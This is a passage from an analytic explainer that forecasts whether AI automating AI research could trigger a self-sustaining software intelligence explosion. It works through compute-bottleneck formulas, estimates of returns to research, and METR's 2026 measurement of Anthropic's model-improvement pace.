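| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.6x | 2.4x | 3.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.7x | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 1 | 0 | 1.7x | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |

At an uplift of 3x, σ hardly affects the research speedup, so a forecaster can estimate that speedup without settling the dispute. At 100x, the rows give very different speedups. The dispute is therefore mostly about what happens after AI can do nearly all the labour of research.

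Epoch AI has argued that compute would stop a software-driven acceleration fairly early. As Tom Davidson of Forethought explains in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI used a ρ of −0.4, which implies that research can reach at most about 6x its present speed. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply limits of roughly 2x to 100x. These estimates come from other parts of the economy, and AI research may be different.

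The equal-weight formula also treats labour and chips alike, so if unlimited labour can speed up research by at most 5.7x, the same limit applies to unlimited chips. Someone who believes that chips are the bottleneck would probably expect a much larger speedup from unlimited chips, and would need a different formula.

AI researchers seem unsure where the limit is. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If we treat those figures as limits in the equal-weight formula, σ is between 0.5 and 0.81.

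### Estimates from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants to keep its costs down will buy more compute per employee, and it will shift further the better compute can replace staff. The data are 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

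Their first estimate measures compute in arithmetic operations and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee rises about sixfold (2^2.58 ≈ 6). With σ that high, abundant labour could make up for a shortage of chips.

The second estimate measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

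The two estimates disagree because operations got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of an operation halves relative to wages while the largest training run grows 20x, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much relative to wages. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is priced per operation, that share grew as compute got cheaper, which suggests that compute could replace staff. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, and spending more on an input as it gets more expensive suggests that companies could not do without it.

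Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data, but its formula implies that accounting for the size of training runs should make no difference, when in fact it reversed the answer.

Their data on research compute are also very rough. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. The method depends only on changes, so the ratio's exact value doesn't matter if it stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments in 2024 shows how much such ratios depend on what counts as research.

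The method would have two problems even with perfect data. It assumes that companies can buy whatever mix of staff and chips they want, but both have often been scarce. It also relies on a decade of fairly gradual change, in which researchers had time to adapt their work to the chips they had. If AI multiplies labour by ten within a year or two, researchers may not adapt as quickly, and σ could be lower for a while than the historical data suggest.

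Newer work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In the *Efficiency vs Capability* model, published in October 2026, Tadepalli covers only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experiment compute for later work.

An experiment could give a better answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure their progress. This would be expensive, although replacing some of the people with AI agents would cut the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If Greenblatt's formula is right, the answers should be about 1.46x, 1.37x and 2x.

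More data from inside companies would also help researchers estimate σ. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate their compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Researchers would need such figures over several years, along with data on staff and prices.

Companies with few chips are another source of evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. For a company with the same labour as a leader but a tenth of the experiment compute, Greenblatt's formula predicts research at 35% of the leader's pace, while a σ of zero implies 10%. The comparison is hard to make because a company that is behind can copy published methods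 or train on a leader's outputs, and so progress faster than its own research would allow.

### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

The two estimates of σ rest on different assumptions about whether research needs experiments near the size of the largest models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson also treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate about an intelligence explosion.

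If an experiment needs a hundredth of the compute of a full training run to predict reliably what would happen at full size, a developer can run a hundred experiments with the compute of one full run. An AI that learned to predict as reliably from a thousandth would let the developer run a thousand, ten times as many. On Greenblatt's formula, this would speed up research by 10^0.45, or 2.8x, the same speedup as a 6.6x uplift would give.

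Forethought's interviewees suggested other ways for abundant labour to save compute. AI could fix subtle bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising experiments early and choose projects more carefully. It could also focus on improvements that need no large experiments, such as better scaffolds. If a team now spends half of its experiment compute on runs that a careful check would have prevented, it could do twice as many useful tests by avoiding them all.

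Small experiments can mislead, because some methods have looked good in small models and disappointed in large ones, while others have done the reverse. An AI relying on them would have to recognise valuable methods from weak early signs, which takes research judgement that has been difficult for AI models. Better predictions of which methods will work in large models could save more compute than any other skill discussed here, but there is little evidence so far that AI can make them.

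### Faster code as a source of experiment compute

Code optimisation affects both inputs to the formula. It saves researchers' time, like other kinds of AI help, and lets the same chips run more experiments. If every experiment runs twice as fast, the formula gives a research speedup of 2^0.45, or 1.37x, with no extra labour. A developer would need a 1.76x uplift to get the same gain from labour alone.

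The gains from saving researchers' time and from running experiments faster multiply. An uplift of 2.83x gives a research speedup of 1.77x, so experiments need to run only about 1.3x as fast to bring the total to 2x. A forecaster who counts only researchers' time could wrongly conclude that a doubling is still some way off.

Faster code is also slightly better than more chips. Ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments at once, but a researcher whose next step depends on the last result still has to wait for it. Code that runs twice as fast halves that wait. Greenblatt leaves this advantage out of the formula and does not expect it to make a huge difference.

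Code optimisation matters more if labour is a poor substitute for compute. Under the equal-weight formula with σ at 0.5, an uplift of 10x makes research 1.8x as fast as before, and even unlimited labour could only raise this to 2x. Making experiments run twice as fast raises the 1.8x to 3.3x. A low σ therefore becomes a weaker reason to expect slow progress as AI gets better at making research code efficient.

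The research speedup is still much smaller than the speedups on benchmarks. If every experiment at a company ran 52x as fast, as Anthropic's small training program did, the formula would give a research speedup of 5.9x. A more realistic 1.5x speedup in experiments would give a research speedup of 1.2x.

Hardware utilisation limits this gain too. If kernels already run at 50% efficiency, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, making them more efficient could speed up research by at most 1.37x. Experimental code may have more room for improvement than production code, since researchers have little reason to tune a program they will run only a few times. Cheap AI labour makes such tuning more worthwhile. In METR's pilot, people with the newer model needed much less time to speed up a fine-tuning script.

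The improvement also has to apply to most of the experiments. If half of a company's experiment compute runs code that becomes twice as fast, and the other half runs code that engineers have already tuned and that gets no faster, the chips can run only 1.33x as many experiments. Research then goes 1.14x as fast.

Faster code usually speeds up the final training run as well as the experiments. If the developer uses this speedup to train a larger model, the experiments that researchers need may grow in proportion. Whitfill and Wu note that, for this reason, better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Researchers therefore get the full 1.37x only if they can keep their experiments the same size or if the developer does not enlarge the final run.

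AI agents also use some of the compute that faster code saves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100% now, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give the current share. If agents took 20% of the chips that used to run experiments, the formula would give a 10% slower pace, cancelling part of the gain from the agents' work.

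Finally, a given saving matters less the faster the supply of chips grows. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If a developer's compute grows at that rate, making experiments twice as fast lets it run as many now as it could otherwise have run about seven months later. For research to pull further ahead of its normal pace, AI would have to keep finding savings of this size, in code that gets closer to the hardware's limits each time.

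## Working out whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on which effect is stronger.

People often call this loop recursive self-improvement. According to METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from AI's capabilities to its own improvement, and others only for fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

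### The growth model

The usual calculation borrows a model that economists use for innovation in general. Let A be software efficiency and L be research input, which for now means labour alone. In the model, A grows at this rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, because some of them do the same work. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, if the number of researchers stays the same.

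Now suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

With these values, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 1.52 × 0.71, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. The pace keeps rising as long as r = λ/β is above 1.

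The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency, A, doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If the number of researchers, L, doubles every year and progress is steady, the boost from extra people, L^λ, must exactly offset the growing difficulty, A^β. That happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of L.

The next table keeps β at 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

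| λ | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First 5 doublings | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 13 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 15 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.11 | 19 months | 50 months | 16 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart over the first five doublings, which already make software 32 times as efficient, but they differ greatly by the twentieth. With λ at 0.6, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months, though real software would hit a limit first.

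Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ, because each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's March 2025 report for Forethought leaves out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling in their model takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% in the table.

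Eth and Davidson calculate that even with that fading loop, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year if the first doubling took one month. They think this may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software, chips and spending combined.

A high r is also not enough unless progress increases the research effort. Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware, measured against research spending. Chips improved quickly for decades without setting off runaway progress, because better chips did not create more chip designers in the way that better AI software could create more AI researchers.

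### Holding experiment compute fixed

If experiment compute is fixed, Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute reduce the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.33 (0.6 × 0.55). With β still at 0.5, r falls to 0.66, so the feedback loop doesn't sustain itself and each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last.

More efficient software can restore the loop by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, effective experiment compute grows in proportion to A. Research input is then A^0.55 × A^0.45 = A, and the exponent returns to 0.6.

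The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each doubling of efficiency increases the number of useful experiments by only a fraction s of a doubling. The exponent becomes 0.6 × (0.55 + 0.45s), which reaches 0.5 when s is 0.63. The loop therefore sustains itself only if the number of useful experiments doubles at least 63% as often as software efficiency does.

This fraction depends on which experiments researchers need. Each improvement in training methods reduces the compute needed to train a model as capable as GPT-3, but not the compute needed for near-frontier experiments. A forecaster who sets s at 1 assumes that researchers can make progress without running more near-frontier experiments.

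### Estimating r from past research

Researchers estimate r from data on the period when people did the research. They compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research input, usually measured by the number of researchers. If efficiency triples each year and the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind from several fields. The most relevant one covers image recognition, for which Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas were:

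- 0.8 for computer chess;
- 1.1 for linear programming, a common method for planning and scheduling;
- 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs;
- 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

These figures measure only efficiency. Eth and Davidson thought that new capabilities might double r, and that improvements after pretraining might double it again. Their best guess for current AI research was therefore between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the supply of chips has stopped growing. That range allows for either a fast explosion or a loop that soon fades.

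Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and with these values each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

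That result depends heavily on λ as well as r. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, so extra people help each other more than they get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about three years.

The most serious problem with fitting r to past data is that compute grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose efficiency, the number of researchers and experiment compute all triple every year. Comparing efficiency with the number of researchers alone gives an r of 1. But if researchers account for only 55% of the growth in research input, the r that applies when compute stops growing is 0.55. Methods that work only at large scale cause a similar error, because researchers could not have found them without ever larger computers.

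Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the true r might be higher than the estimates. Most of the data leave out improvements made after pretraining. A very capable AI researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, so counting researchers may miss much of the benefit from better models.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill measure labour by counting published researchers, which skews the estimate if neighbouring fields contribute ideas and grow at a different rate. Existing estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a set of chips can run depends on the efficiency of running a model, and nobody knows whether r is similar for both. Finally, economists have checked this kind of model against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the growth rates in an intelligence explosion.

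Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden show how much judgement goes into a single figure for r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training can produce a better model, not just more copies | 2.8 |
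| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The second row doubles r as a compromise: small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying it by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final r of 1.02 and 2.5 gives 1.5, so this one disputed adjustment can determine whether the loop barely sustains itself or accelerates strongly. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that r is above 1.

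### Forecasting the size of an explosion

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI can fully automate AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume that compute then stays constant, that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons, and that increases in effective compute keep improving models as much as they have in recent years.

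The simulation begins with software progress speeding up by between 2x and 32x, with a median of 8x. A simple calculation gives a higher figure, 15x. If labour and compute contribute equally to progress and λ is 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

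They also had to guess how far software can improve. They assume the first fully automated researchers will take about 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ over a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would make training about 10,000 times as efficient, and they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. They then multiply this by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because better data and freedom from biological constraints could let AI learn more efficiently than people do.

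The total is between 6 and 16 factors of ten, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both software and compute. Davidson and Houlden call this a massive remaining uncertainty. Epoch AI has documented a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, but Davidson and Houlden know of no example of a much larger gain.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. A year of progress here means the combined gains from software and compute in a year at their recent pace. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, three years of progress in one requires software to advance six times as fast as usual.

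These percentages depend much more on the initial jump than on the feedback loop. Suppose the pace of progress jumps once and then stays constant for a year. The jump must be at least 6x to produce three years of progress, and at least 20x to produce ten. The range that Davidson and Houlden use for the jump gives a 60% chance of at least 6x and a 17% chance of at least 20x, which almost exactly match their results. The runs in which the loop accelerates and the runs in which it fades seem to roughly cancel out. Accepting the 60% figure therefore doesn't require believing that progress will compound.

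The acceleration is also quite short in the median case. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit of software. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. The median distance to the limit is 11 factors of ten, so progress accelerates for a little under two of them and then slows down, although it is still very fast for some time.

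This helps explain why Davidson and Houlden disagree with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one factor of ten of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden reply that it will probably last for at least several. But in their own model, the accelerating phase lasts for just one factor of ten if r starts at 1.1 instead of 1.2. The two sides may disagree less about when acceleration ends than about how much fast progress follows.

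### The time each round takes

The growth model treats progress as continuous, but a developer has to train each new AI model before it can help with research. If training always takes three months, faster research cannot shorten the loop below three months.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If methods become 30 times more efficient, a developer could make the next training run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining without starting again.

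In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assumed that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. In a typical accelerating run, the pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five. The chance of achieving three years of progress in one year stayed at about 57%. This version assumes that developers can keep shortening training, so it does not show what happens if they can't.

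In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord shows mathematically that progress can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time for one round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Recent economic models therefore make this kind of growth look easier to achieve than it is.

Progress can still be faster than exponential without a mathematical singularity. If each round takes a year and the yearly gains are 3x, 9x and 81x, as in the earlier example of a compounding speedup, the gains grow explosively but are always finite. For someone planning a few years ahead, this could be almost as disruptive as a singularity.

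### The strength of today's loop

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies when AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, doubling software efficiency increases research input by less than the model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three quantities:

loop strength = r × research gain per capability point × capability points gained from better software

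The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. The capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research input have each grown about 3x a year. They estimate that a model gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or 4.5 points when it doubles. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore increase research input by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

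To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear uplift. The two models are 16 points apart. If AI now gives Anthropic's researchers a 4x uplift, as those researchers estimated in the March poll, each point raised the uplift by about 9% (ln 4 / 16). The loop strength is then 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration needs to sustain itself.

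This is probably too high, because the staff probably overestimated their uplift and labour is only one part of research input. But the result also depends on the normal pace of algorithmic progress. If methods improve 10x a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research input still grows 3x, r is 2.1 instead of 1. The next table shows the combined effect of these uncertainties, using a labour share of 0.55 in all but the last row.

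| Researcher uplift over 16 points | Growth in research input | Loop strength if methods improve 3x a year | Loop strength if methods improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt) | 1.27x | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5x (Kwa) | 1.66x | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 2.14x | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 4x, without the labour share | 4x | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. Naam (2026) cites the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and argues that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The table gives that range for uplifts of 2.5x and 1.55x if methods improve 3x a year, so Naam's conclusion is reasonable for the loop's average strength up to spring 2026.

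However, the average may be a poor guide to the next model, because the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the uplift at Anthropic has risen from 4x in March to the 12x that staff now informally report, research input has grown by a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.8, since March. With r at 1, that would meet the condition if Anthropic's models gained fewer than four points over the same period. The 4x and 12x figures may both be too high, but the example shows how quickly the answer could change.

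A weak loop today is also limited evidence about full automation, because people still do much of the research that the 9% figure covers. Naam doubts that full automation would cause a runaway explosion. Once AI does all of the research, the result depends mainly on r and on whether better software can let the same compute support more experiments.

Naam also argues that there is no sign of acceleration, that impressive results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. The claim about acceleration is already out of date, because shortly after Naam published it in September 2026, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. The argument about resources still holds and is why the growth model includes β. Naam accepts that the forecast could be wrong and calls for better data.

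### Growth spurts from code optimisation

AI helps with some parts of research much more than others, which could make a feedback loop look self-sustaining for a while. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts. Suppose each part uses half of the total compute, and AI improves only one of them. Making that part 100 times as efficient cuts total compute to 50.5% of its original level, so the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Another hundredfold improvement in the same part raises overall efficiency by only about 1%.

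Progress on the easy part can therefore speed up for several rounds and then stop mattering, unless AI also starts to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and less where checking takes more, as with designing a new model. Speedups on code-optimisation tasks take few resources to check, so a forecaster who measures r or the loop strength on such tasks alone could mistake a temporary acceleration for a lasting one.

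AI systems could keep the feedback loop going by getting better at improving algorithms, even if they improved much less at other work, because the loop needs only the narrow abilities that help with AI research. They could therefore progress rapidly on coding and mathematics but slowly on tasks for which good data are scarce or results are hard to check.

### A separate loop through cheaper inference

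Cunningham and colleagues describe a separate feedback loop in which AI finds ways to reduce the compute needed for inference, which means running a trained model. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or let each one think for longer. Those researchers find training methods that produce better models, and the better models find more ways to reduce inference compute.

The strength of the inference loop adds to that of the main loop. If the main loop has a strength of 0.56, the inference loop needs a strength of only 0.44 for the two to sustain an acceleration. Code optimisation should be especially useful in the inference loop, because much of the work there is making existing programs run faster.

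The evidence so far suggests that the inference loop is weak. In the Expenditure Horizon study, agents tried to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Each 1% speedup by people cost about $2,500, but their returns diminished much more slowly. If extra spending on agents achieves little, cheaper inference will not speed up research much either.

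The agents' curve comes from a single run on one contest whose code people had already improved many times. A better model's gains might also level off later, which would make cheap inference more valuable. The result therefore supports setting a low value for the inference loop now and measuring it again with each new generation of models.

A forecast based on software alone leaves out another feedback loop, which runs through money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop could not, but it is slower because companies have to buy the chips and build data centres.

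### Tasks that AI cannot do

Even a few tasks that only people can do could weaken the loop. Ignoring experiment compute, suppose AI does a fraction f of research tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest. If the two kinds of work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, research labour grows as A^f when software (A) improves. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the loop sustains itself only if 0.6 × f is above 0.5, so AI must do more than 83% of the tasks. If AI's work is a poor substitute for the remaining human work, even 90% may not be enough for long.

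The usual reply is that f will not stay fixed. Each newly automated task speeds up research further, so progress can accelerate while automation is spreading, even if the feedback loop would fade at any fixed level of automation. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson, Halperin and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research produces explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow research.

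Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises a related objection, that adding agents and compute produces more friction and repeated work. In the growth model, this means a lower λ. If β is 0.5, the loop fades if friction cuts λ from 0.6 to below 0.5. The essay also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, in which progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. This corresponds to a higher β. Researchers could test the friction claim by giving the same research problem to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with experiment compute per agent held constant, and measuring how much faster the larger teams progress.

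## Measuring acceleration inside an AI developer and finding its cause

A forecaster can use estimates of researcher uplift and experiment compute to predict how fast a developer's models should improve, then compare that prediction with how fast they have actually improved. The comparison needs a scale that covers several years of progress. A single benchmark rarely does, because models can go from failing most of it to passing nearly all of it within a year or two.

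### How a capability index works

The best-known capability index is the one behind the earlier calculation of loop strength, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes how it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores under this formula:

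expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

α sets how steeply scores on a benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Two models from different years can be placed on the same scale even if they took none of the same tests, as long as other models' results link the tests they took.

Suppose α is 0.1. A model whose ability is 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 40 points above scores 98%. Small errors in the score therefore matter more on easy benchmarks. An error of one percentage point changes the estimated ability by 0.4 points for a model that scores 50%, but by about 5 points for one that scores 98%.

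The slope of the index over time measures the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

Detecting such a change takes time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154 on the ECI, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a developer's models normally gain about 15 points a year, that interval covers more than five months of progress. Doubling the pace for three months would add fewer than four extra points, which is about the size of the error in one model's score. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer version of the index with better-justified error estimates.

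Epoch AI has compared several shapes for the trend, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and curves that keep getting steeper. Its test for a break penalises the extra complexity, because a line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't. A line with one break means the pace changed once, while an exponential curve means it is still rising, but the two can look almost the same for the first year.

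### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

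The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader's analysis of METR's graph (dprkay, 2026) puts the new slope at 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. If AECI has roughly the same scale as the ECI, where doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, the old slope corresponds to effective compute growing about 10x a year, close to the 12x expected from normal growth in training compute and algorithmic progress. The new slope corresponds to almost 90x a year.

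METR combined the index with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Brinsa reports that most of the team, but not all, reached this conclusion.

The interval from 1.5x to 2.8x leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on METR's assumption about the spread of task difficulty, which nobody can observe directly. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, models that have recently begun to solve them have improved more than the index shows. Alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR thought most of the alternative difficulty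 assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggested that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which would make the later increase look larger.

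METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Outside observers have only public release dates, which also depend on how long a company tests a model or waits to launch it. If that delay grows by two months over a year, twelve months of progress appears to take fourteen months.

Readers cannot check most of the case for METR's conclusion. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could at least report where the redactions mattered, and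 it kept control of its conclusions.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above the trend.

One explanation is that Mythos Preview belongs to a new, larger class of models. In that case, Anthropic may have gained several months of progress at once without any lasting change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, raises the possibility that later models will return to a slower trend. It also shows that the measured acceleration depended heavily on where the analyst put the break in the trend. The new slope was 1.86 times the old one with one choice and 4.28 times with another. A single high score near the end of a short series can considerably change the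 slope of the fitted line.

The newer internal models make it less plausible that there was only a jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone could argue for this from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models do not fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x.

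A jump followed by a smaller acceleration is still possible. dprkay found that the data fit quite well if the slope after Mythos Preview is 1.63 times the slope before it. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. At METR's new slope, Anthropic gained 29 points in a year. If 5.8 points came from a one-off jump, the other 23 are about 1.5 times the old yearly gain. A forecaster who expects no further jumps should therefore predict a pace closer to 1.5x than 2x for the following year, unless the pace keeps rising.

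### Comparing a forecast with the measured pace

A forecaster needs to convert an estimate of researcher uplift into an overall pace of progress before comparing it with the index. The next table does this using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour and his guess that better methods supply two-thirds of normal progress. The conversion assumes that experiment compute and training compute stay on their old trends, and it leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

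| Researcher uplift | Research speedup | Overall pace | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1x | 15 |
| 1.55x (Greenblatt, early 2026) | 1.3x | 1.2x | 18 |
| 2.5x (Kwa, spring 2026) | 1.7x | 1.4x | 22 |
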